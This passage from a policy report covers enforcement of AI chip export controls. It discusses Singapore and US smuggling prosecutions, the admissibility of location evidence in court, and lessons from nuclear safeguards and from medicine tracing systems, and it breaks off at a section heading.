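Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors are relying on an ordinary fraud offence in an ongoing case over false end-user statements. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the offence carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both.

The main defendants worked for the Aperia Group, which bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that chief executive Alan Wei, chief financial officer Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon are charged with conspiring to tell these suppliers falsely that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. The alleged lies ran from November 2023 to February 2025. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for a company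 called Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | After an anonymous tip, police arrest and charge Wei, Woon and Li |
| March 2025 | Prosecutors put the alleged offences at more than US$390 million |
| April 2026 | Police charge Lim over statements to Dell |
| July 2026 | Police charge four companies, bring further charges against the four individuals and bar the sale of a house worth about S$55 million |
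| November 2026 | Police charge a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies face charges |

The US$390 million figure comes from Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. Wei now faces 11 charges and, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), allegedly used more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy a house. The authorities have said the servers went on to Malaysia and probably contained items under US export controls, but have not announced where the servers ended up.

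The November charges depend on who bought the servers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi was a senior officer purportedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces 41 charges, each carrying up to 10 years in prison. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as charges of consenting to money laundering by the two companies.

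If Aperia promised Dell that it would be the end user and then sold the servers, the sales contradict the promise wherever the servers are. A timed reply couldn't have revealed the sales. If transfer reports had been compulsory, Aperia would have had to disclose each sale or break the reporting rule as well.

Police were less successful with Megaspeed, which they began investigating at the same time. They wanted to know whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that police could not rely on the companies' declarations alone and needed records from other countries. Super Micro gave them limited cooperation. Singapore first asked US officials for help with the company in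 July 2025 and repeated the request several times, but by 12 November 2026 it had received little help.

In February 2026, police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed, so they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning. The investigation into the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

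Location records could have supplied the fact the police lacked, provided that the servers had been answering pings and whoever held the records was willing to share them. An American agency running the landmarks could learn that a chip had left Johor without Malaysia's help, but the Singapore police would need American help to find this out. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that Singapore and the US are setting up a mechanism to help enforce the US chip controls. An agreed way to request location logs and sales records would be a useful part of it.

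### Two American cases involving false paperwork

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). They allegedly falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Investigators also traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, which are harder to explain away as a mistake than a wrong description on a form.

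Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and, according to Covering Katy News, up to five on the export count. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He agreed to cooperate with the authorities. An insider's testimony can be more useful than either record because the insider can tell a jury what the others knew.

Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. People working for Gong allegedly removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses, put on labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared the chips to be generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China, and discussed what story to tell after officials detained a shipment. Relabelling and cover stories are good evidence of wilfulness because an honest exporter has little reason for either. The Wire China reports that both men pleaded not guilty.

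It also notes that the government announced the case on the same day it said it would allow sales to China of the H200, and many of the smuggled chips were H200s. A later change of policy doesn't excuse an earlier unlicensed export, but it means a prosecutor has to prove when each chip moved as well as where it went. Dated pings and sales reports could both help.

The second case is at an earlier stage. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on a three-count indictment. The Department of Justice alleges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. The alleged exports took place in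 2023 and 2024, ending about two years before the arrest. Pings from landmarks might have revealed the diversion within days, but prosecutors would still have needed the paperwork to connect the servers to Lui.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

American agents already use location evidence in some investigations. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments of AI chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Its sources described trackers in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers, and sometimes inside the servers. In one 2024 shipment, agents reportedly put large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and the servers. They used the trackers partly to build cases against the people profiting from the trade.

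A hidden tracker works while the crate is in transit, when a chip without power can't respond to a ping. It also reports a position instead of a maximum distance. But agents have to choose the shipment beforehand, and the tracker follows the box or server it is attached to. If someone moves the chips to another server, the tracker no longer shows where they are, whereas an attested ping comes from the chip itself.

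Reuters cited court papers in which one alleged smuggling conspirator warned another to check servers carefully for trackers. A message like that would help prove that the sender knew the shipment was illegal, even if the tracker failed. An unexplained firewall rule that blocked only the landmark servers would be similar but much weaker evidence, because companies routinely block unfamiliar traffic.

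### Getting machine records into an American court

Before a jury can see a location log, the prosecutor has to authenticate it, which means offering enough evidence that the log is what the prosecutor claims it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. A witness can authenticate a machine's output by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing instead, as long as the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

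Authenticating a result doesn't prove that it is correct. Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a defendant can still object that certified output is unreliable. For example, even if a certificate established that a log came from the Hong Kong landmark, the defence could argue that the landmark's clock was wrong.

The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Purely machine-made data is generally not hearsay, since no person made the statement.

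The federal appeals court for the western states applied this principle to a dispute about location in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested a man near the Mexican border, and he said he had been on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a marker at the GPS coordinates that an agent had recorded. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, although a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. It treated possible malfunction or tampering as a question of authentication.

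The same reasoning should cover the time a landmark measures and the signature a chip produces, but not the words "declared site: Johor" in the next column, because a person typed them. BIS should therefore keep the raw measurements separate from anything staff or owners have entered.

Transfer reports are statements by people, so they can raise hearsay objections. Courts usually admit a defendant's own report readily, though, because the rules let prosecutors use defendants' statements against them. Prosecutors can also offer a false report to show that the defendant lied. This raises no hearsay problem, because they aren't asking the jury to believe the report.

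A report by someone else, such as an honest server maker, needs an exception to the hearsay rule. The business-records exception covers records that a company makes as a regular part of its work, at about the time of the event and with information from someone who knew about it. A routine report filed within seven days of a sale should fit well, but one that the server maker reconstructed two years later at a prosecutor's request probably wouldn't. The judge can also exclude a business record if its source seems untrustworthy, so prosecutors may be able to use a shell company's paperwork only as evidence of a lie.

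An expert would normally have to explain to the jury how a delay in milliseconds is converted into a distance in kilometres. Under Rule 702, the prosecutor must show that the expert more likely than not used enough data and reliable methods, and applied those methods properly. The speed-of-light limit is the safest basis for the conversion, because a defence lawyer could object that about one measurement in twenty falls outside the calibrated curve in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The expert would also need records of the landmark's clock tests, and preferably matching results from several landmarks.

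The expert must be careful about relying on colleagues. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert had told a jury what an absent analyst's laboratory report said. The Supreme Court held that an expert who passes on such statements, when they were made for use in a prosecution, violates the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Furman reports that lower courts disagree over whether an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it. If a BIS analyst writes a report for trial concluding that a chip was near Hong Kong, that analyst should testify.

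### A rule for machine evidence that may never arrive

A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards for expert testimony to some "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. During the public comment period, from August 2025 to February 2026, many people said "machine-generated" was too broad. In May, the advisory committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in nearly all cases, but did not recommend adopting it. Proskauer reports that the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

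The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A timer and a signature check hardly fit that definition, but a program that used replies from 80 landmarks to predict which city a chip was in might. This is another reason to give a jury the simplest calculation that proves the point.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The advisory committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine a program. Neither approach would have much effect on a simple timed reply if a qualified expert explains it in court.

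The redraft's notes would still be useful to anyone designing a location system. They suggest that judges ask whether independent evaluators have tested the system in similar conditions, whether it keeps records that others can audit, and whether the other side can examine it. A landmark operator could prepare for these questions by saving every reply, including the failures, and letting a defence expert rerun the calculation.

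### What a defence lawyer would attack

A good defence lawyer would probably accept the physics of the location check and challenge everything else about it. The check gives only a maximum distance, so if the charge is that a company moved chips from Johor to Singapore without a licence, a 100 km circle that includes both places can't prove which one the chips were in. The lawyer could also suggest that someone had copied the chip's key. The prosecutor would then need to produce the chip itself, for example, or evidence that the key was never used from two places.

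The lawyer would also ask who kept the data. Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong, so its finding that a customer's chips are missing may be more believable, although Nvidia could also want to shift blame onto the customer. In November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks on Megaspeed had found everything in place, and a defendant in such a case would want the jury to hear that. Logs from independent landmarks would give both sides better evidence.

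A chip's failure to respond to location checks would do little on its own to help the prosecution, because a broken network card could also explain it. But the timing could support other evidence, for example if 64 chips stopped responding the day after a broker's payment arrived.

Evidence and witnesses abroad are harder to obtain. American prosecutors can't compel a warehouse manager in Malaysia to testify, and China is unlikely to help them inspect a data centre in Shenzhen. Foreign companies' records may arrive months late or without the certificate a court needs. A registry could reduce this problem by collecting reports and signatures at each sale, before anyone has a reason to withhold them.

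No court had ruled on attested chip location by early December 2026. Judges have yet to decide whether a chip's signature is enough to authenticate a reply, whether timing a chip over the internet satisfies Rule 702, and how much of the landmark network a defendant may inspect. An American company might also argue that compulsory pings are a search that requires a warrant. These questions could take years to settle, because they rarely reach a judge when defendants plead guilty. Hsu pleaded guilty, and so did a broker in the Super Micro case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, though the company's co-founder denies the charges.

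## What nuclear safeguards show about checking declarations

No government has yet compared a full register of AI chips with the chips' measured locations. The closest precedent is nuclear inspections. For more than 50 years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has collected governments' reports of the uranium and plutonium they hold and sent inspectors to check those reports.

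Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty requires each of them to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The standard text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, sets the goal of detecting any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time. The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. BIS has no such figure for chips, though it would need one to decide how many to check.

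### The inspection cycle

1. When the agreement takes effect, the government sends the agency an initial report on all the nuclear material it must declare. The agency uses this to build a single inventory for the country.
2. The government describes each nuclear facility, including its location, its layout and the route that material takes through it. It has to do so before any material arrives, and inspectors can compare the description with the building. The agency then divides the site into "material balance areas", zones in which it can track everything that enters or leaves.
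3. Whenever material enters or leaves an area, the operator records the batch, the date, and the sender or recipient. The government reports these inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month.
4. From time to time the operator counts and measures everything in the area. The government sends in the result within another 30 days, with a list of every batch.
5. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's own records, and the records with the material. They count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory.
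6. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched what the inspectors counted.

The agreement also limits the inspectors. On a routine visit they may go only to agreed "strategic points", and routine inspection of a reactor is limited to 50 person-days a year. They must give at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits unannounced.

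An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can alter the records first. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes a remedy called a mailbox declaration. A fuel factory might send details of its receipts, stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox every day, and inspectors then arrive at short notice, after the operator has already declared its figures. A chip registry could use the same method for air-gapped data centres, with owners filing a daily list of which servers were in which racks.

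Seals could help with chips that are still in their crates. The agency's simpler seals are loops of wire or optical fibre with unique markings, while its electronic ones monitor the loop continuously and log every opening. Neither kind prevents theft, but an intact seal lets inspectors rely on their last count, which the agency calls maintaining "continuity of knowledge". A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the material again. An electronic seal on a crate of servers would record an opening even while the chips were switched off and unable to answer a ping, but it wouldn't show that someone had flown the unopened crate to Shenzhen.

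### The balance equation

At the end of each period the agency calculates how much material is missing from an area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg, ships 350 kg and finds 1,046 kg at the final count:

1,000 + 400 − 350 − 1,046 = 4 kg

Probably nobody has stolen the 4 kg. Powder sticks to pipes, and every scale has some error. The agency's glossary lists the expected uncertainty in the balance as about 0.3% for a factory like this one, or roughly 4 kg here, and 1% for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year, its balance could be off by 8 kg, enough for a bomb, through measurement error alone.

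Chips avoid this problem because an auditor can count them. As the Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* explains, the balance for separate items should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem that somebody should investigate. If the Johor data centre starts with 2,000 chips, receives 160, ships 80 and has 2,072 at the final count, eight are missing:

2,000 + 160 − 80 − 2,072 = 8 chips

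The eight-chip discrepancy amounts to one server, and weighing error can't explain it, as it could with nuclear material. A clerical error still might, and a list of device identity keys would show which eight chips to ask about.

When the balance is exact, a thief can't pass off a loss as measurement error, a method the agency calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Two other methods would still work with chips. The thief can record a false loss or discard to balance the books, as an owner would by reporting that stolen chips had burned out. Or the thief can empty the container and leave the books alone, so that the records balance until someone looks inside. The alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case were a version of this second method. A zero balance is therefore only as reliable as the check on the closing stock.

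### Pairing the two ends of a shipment

The agency should have two reports of every movement between two balance areas. The sender's report names the destination and the receiver's report names the origin, so the agency can match them by batch and date. If the sender declares 100 kg of uranium powder in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kg. The agency tests whether measurement error could account for it. It also adds up the differences over several periods, because a thief could take a small amount from each drum.

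For larger exports, the sending country must notify the agency in advance, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. Importing countries have a similar duty. Under the agreement, the exporting country remains responsible for the material until the importing country takes over, no later than arrival.

Chip shipments would be easier to match to receipts than uranium shipments, since 64 keys sent either match 64 keys received or they don't. The advance notice is worth copying because it creates an open entry. If a seller announces a shipment and no buyer confirms it within, say, 30 days, the registry can query it automatically. The rule on responsibility would also help, because when a crate vanishes between a distributor, a freight company and a reseller, each can claim that another was responsible for it.

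Matching reports from the sender and receiver are better evidence of a real transfer for uranium than for chips. When uranium is shipped internationally, different governments usually report the shipment and the receipt, so they would have to conspire to invent a delivery. A chip smuggler can quickly register companies to act as both buyer and seller, then file matching reports from both.

### Iraq: accurate accounts of the wrong places

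Before the 1991 Gulf War, agency inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel where it should be. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had built enrichment plants at sites it had never declared, and had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

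Iraq's declarations to inspectors were largely correct but left out its weapons programme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early safeguards system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many countries have since adopted. It gives the agency more information and access to more places. The agency usually has to give 24 hours' notice, but it can give as little as two hours for other buildings at a site that inspectors are already visiting. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and have a laboratory check it for uranium or plutonium particles. To find secret sites, the agency relies partly on tips from national intelligence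 services.

Reconciling chip records could fail in the same way. The records for Johor could match perfectly while other chips sat in a warehouse that no one had declared. BIS has an advantage, though, because it can start closer to the source. The standard nuclear agreement doesn't apply full safeguards to uranium in mining or ore processing, so a country may have ore that never entered the accounts. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, and if those factories' counts are complete, the records will start with every chip included.

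### North Korea: a false declaration as a lead

In its initial report to the agency in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear complex.

The samples contradicted the report. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when someone separated a sample. The results pointed to several separations over several years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste, which suggested that there was more of both. American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it was leaving the treaty.

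Without the declaration, the traces of plutonium the laboratory found would have proved little, because the plant was built to handle plutonium. North Korea had declared one operation and 90 grams, which gave the inspectors a specific claim to disprove. They also learned from the false statement what to ask for next. This is a good argument for keeping transfer reports even if some owners lie in them.

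Detection did not settle the matter, however. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iran: a good record that went out of date

Iran's case shows how quickly an accurate inventory loses its value once inspectors lose access. Iran first restricted access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could still measure uranium at declared plants, but it lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) acknowledges that the agency can no longer give any figure for Iran's centrifuges.

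The larger break came on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its staff for safety. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

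The agency's June 2026 report still gives its stockpile estimate as of 13 June 2025:

| Enriched uranium | Estimate |
|---|---|
| As uranium hexafluoride gas compound, up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Same, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Same, up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Same, up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| In other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total (after rounding) | 9,874.9 kg |

The 440.9 kg matters most because it is the closest to weapons-grade uranium, which is about 90% enriched. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* cites an agency yardstick by which it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The estimate was good because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that material themselves. But the agency can't establish how much uranium Iran has today, where it is or whether Iran has stopped enriching.

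As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them later (Arms Control Association, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). It may therefore have moved some of the material. In February 2026, the agency reported regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The agency couldn't tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

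Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's November report, in which the agency said it still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Nobody has been able to check any part of Iran's declaration.

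The agency can't force its way in. On 9 September 2026 its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any action by the Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replies that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, and that talks on monitoring can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It did let inspectors into the Bushehr power station in June and September. Its refusal elsewhere is suspicious, but a country that expects more bombing has a reason to hide the location of its uranium even if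 it isn't building a weapon.

A chip registry should therefore show, next to each declared address, the date on which the chip last signed a challenge there. Without that date, a reader can't tell whether an entry such as "2,000 chips, Johor" was checked this morning or a year ago. A gap in checking is easier to repair for chips than for uranium. A chip that comes back online can prove its identity in seconds, while the IAEA would have to find Iran's uranium, measure it and account for any difference.

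### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't need to examine everything. Suppose 5% of the servers in a large fleet are missing and an inspector picks 60 from the list at random. The chance that all 60 are present is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. That chance depends on the share of servers missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 60 checks work almost as well for 100,000 servers as for 1,000. If only 1% were missing, the same 60 checks would find a gap 45% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to get back to 95%.

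The agency starts from the amount it wants to be able to detect. Its basic formula for the number of items to check is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a thief would have to take to reach the target amount. Suppose BIS wants a 95% chance of noticing if 10 of the 250 servers in Johor have gone:

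250 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 65 servers

To have the same chance of noticing that a single server is missing, the inspector would have to check 238 of the 250. Sampling is therefore much better at finding large gaps than small ones.

BIS would need an equivalent of the "significant quantity" for chips. One candidate is the computing limit in its November rule on renting to Chinese companies, equal to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, or 12,500 servers, inspectors would have to check about 390 servers, roughly 3% of the fleet, for a 95% chance of detecting a loss that large. The periodic audits that the Chip Security Act would allow could use the same calculation.

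The arithmetic assumes that the inspector chooses the servers, that the owner has no time to fill the gaps, and that each check is thorough. The agency distinguishes a "gross defect", in which nearly all the material in an item is gone, from a "partial defect", in which some remains. An owner could remove three chips from each server and leave five running, so the inspector needs a signature from all eight chips in each sampled server, or 480 signatures for a sample of 60.

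### What chips lack

IAEA inspectors have a right of entry because governments granted it by treaty. BIS has no such right in Malaysia or Japan and needs the consent of the owner and the host government. But BIS can refuse an owner's next licence without a Security Council vote, and the IAEA has no comparable power over Iran.

The agency also answers to a board of member governments, including some friendly to the country under inspection. BIS works for one side in a technological rivalry, so a Malaysian company may well doubt its neutrality. Even the agency faces such suspicion. Iran complained in November about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

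Iran's declared nuclear programme consists of 22 facilities and one other location. AI chips can run in any building with enough power and cooling, and an eight-chip server needs only about 12 kilowatts. A smuggler can therefore split a shipment among dozens of ordinary commercial sites, which would be much harder with an enrichment plant.

Uranium and plutonium also give off radiation. An inspector can measure it through the wall of a sealed drum, and a detector at a doorway can register spent fuel going past. Swabs may reveal enrichment long after the equipment has been removed. A chip that is switched off emits nothing and leaves no trace in an empty room, so an inspector can identify it only by its label. But a running chip, unlike uranium, can identify itself to a landmark server in another country.

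### Applying the model to AI

Baker's study asks whether countries could verify a treaty on AI training by inspecting data centres and the security features of their chips. He reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements: those to prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failures. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems.

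He concludes that the main difficulties of checking chips could be reduced to a level that governments have managed before. For example, nearly all countries agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what countries accept for nuclear inspections. For this to work, engineers would have to develop secure ways in advance to inspect chips without exposing an owner's data, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

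A later study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, builds the lesson of Iraq into its design. It separates checking the declared uses of AI chips from checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second task means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. The study proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

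- security features in the chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology. The study predicts that determined countries could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress, so relying on attested location alone would be risky. It also notes that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. BIS could treat a chip owner's refusal to admit an inspector the same way.

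Both studies concern agreements between countries over thousands of chips, and the 2025 one covers only operations that run for months. Export enforcement involves much smaller quantities, and shell companies that have made no such agreement and have no reputation to protect.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different objection. Nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards, and the paper argues that no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. This problem is serious for a treaty on what AI models may do, but less serious for chip tracking, because counting servers and timing a signed reply are physical measurements that a rival's experts could repeat. The objection still applies to what customers do with the chips they rent.

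## What tracing medicines and cigarettes has shown

Nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of declared facilities, while AI chips pass through distributors and resellers like ordinary goods. The largest systems for tracing ordinary goods cover prescription medicines and cigarettes. These systems give every pack its own number and have produced years of evidence on what such records help detect.

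### American medicines: records that pass from seller to buyer

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines out of pharmacies. Manufacturers print a square barcode on each pack. Freyr's *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers* lists the barcode's contents as a product code, a serial number, a lot number identifying the manufacturing batch, and an expiry date.

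Whenever a company sells the pack on, it must give the buyer details of the product, the date and both parties. It must also state that it is licensed and bought the pack from a licensed company. Until November 2023, the seller also had to pass on a "pedigree", the trade's name for a history of every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. The law then replaced this history with electronic records of individual packs, and each company keeps its own. To reconstruct a pack's route, an investigator has to ask each company in turn, because the United States has no central database of these sales. The records stop at the pharmacy because the law doesn't count dispensing to a patient as a transaction.

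Pharmacies also send unopened packs back to wholesalers, who resell them. Before reselling a pack, the wholesaler must ask the manufacturer whether it issued the pack's code, and the manufacturer has 24 hours to reply. This check exposes invented codes but not copies of genuine ones, and it doesn't show where the pack has been since it left the factory.

Tracing of individual packs has started very late. It was due in November 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first delayed enforcement and then issued exemptions. The table gives the exemptions' end dates from FDA's *Waivers and exemptions beyond stabilization period* and, for small pharmacies, the later date from FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*.

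| Type of company | Exemption ends |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees | 27 November 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2027 |

In December 2026, 13 years after the law passed, the full requirements therefore apply to most of the supply chain but not to small pharmacies or, in some respects, to the companies that deal with them. The FDA granted the latest extension on 6 August 2026, less than four months before the previous one ran out. Small pharmacies must still investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) from NCPA, an association of independent pharmacists.

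A pharmacy doesn't have to apply for the exemption or tell the FDA when it uses it, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains. This saves paperwork but leaves the FDA without a list of the pharmacies using the exemption. If BIS exempted small buyers from reporting chip purchases, it would do better to make them claim the exemption once, so that it knew where its records were incomplete.

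### Europe: one check at the pharmacy

The European Union chose a simpler design, which has applied since February 2019. The manufacturer uploads each pack's code to a database and seals the pack so that tampering shows. The pharmacist scans the code when dispensing the medicine, and the system marks the pack as used. ABDA's *securPharm* (2026), from Germany's federation of pharmacists' associations, explains that a second attempt to dispense the same pack sets off an alarm.

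If a counterfeiter copies one genuine code onto 1,000 fake packs, the first pack a pharmacist scans will pass, and every later one will raise an alert. The alert doesn't show which pack is genuine, and the first patient may already have gone home with a fake. A chip's secret device identity key is much harder to copy than a printed code.

Wholesalers have to check packs only in certain cases, such as when they buy from a less direct source. The database therefore records that a pack left the factory and reached a patient, but little about the weeks in between. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) notes that the system gives no overview of stocks and doesn't locate packs. Some manufacturers want to turn it into a full tracing system, partly to help with shortages.

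False alerts nearly overwhelmed the system at first. About 3% of all scans produced one, according to ECA Academy's *Track & Trace*. Some manufacturers had uploaded their data wrongly or not at all, and some pharmacies had badly configured scanners. RAPS's *40% of manufacturers fail to connect* reported that the organisation running the central hub wanted the rate to fall at least a hundredfold before governments enforced the rules strictly. In the meantime, governments let pharmacists dispense packs that had raised an alert if the packaging looked right. Six countries still allowed this in March 2024.

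Queirós, in *EMVO and EMVS Update*, gives the hub's latest figures. The alert rate was down to 0.08% in December 2025, a large improvement but still above the target of 0.05%. The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so if that rate applies to all of them, it still produces a great many alerts:

14,000,000,000 × 0.0008 ≈ 11 million alerts a year

Very few of these alerts involve a fake medicine. The European Medicines Agency recorded 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and mid-2024. That count excludes medicines approved only by national authorities, and one case can involve many packs, but almost all the alerts must still have been false.

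Careful work can make these alerts rare. Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish part of the system, reports an alert rate of about 0.01% in 2025, or about 45 alerts on a typical weekday with 450,000 checks. BIS couldn't count on matching this rate, because a network of landmark servers is subject to congestion and detours that don't affect a barcode scanner. Some of the same mistakes would occur with chips. For example, if a chipmaker forgot to send the registry a batch of public keys, thousands of genuine chips would look like fakes.

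False alerts also led some pharmacists to skip scanning packs. They told the Commission's researchers that alerts delayed them and annoyed patients. In September 2023, pharmacies and hospitals were failing to check out 26% of the packs they dispensed, though by December 2025 the share had fallen to 10%. Owners of AI chips might similarly block a landmark server that kept raising alarms about chips that hadn't moved.

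### The Gilead bottles

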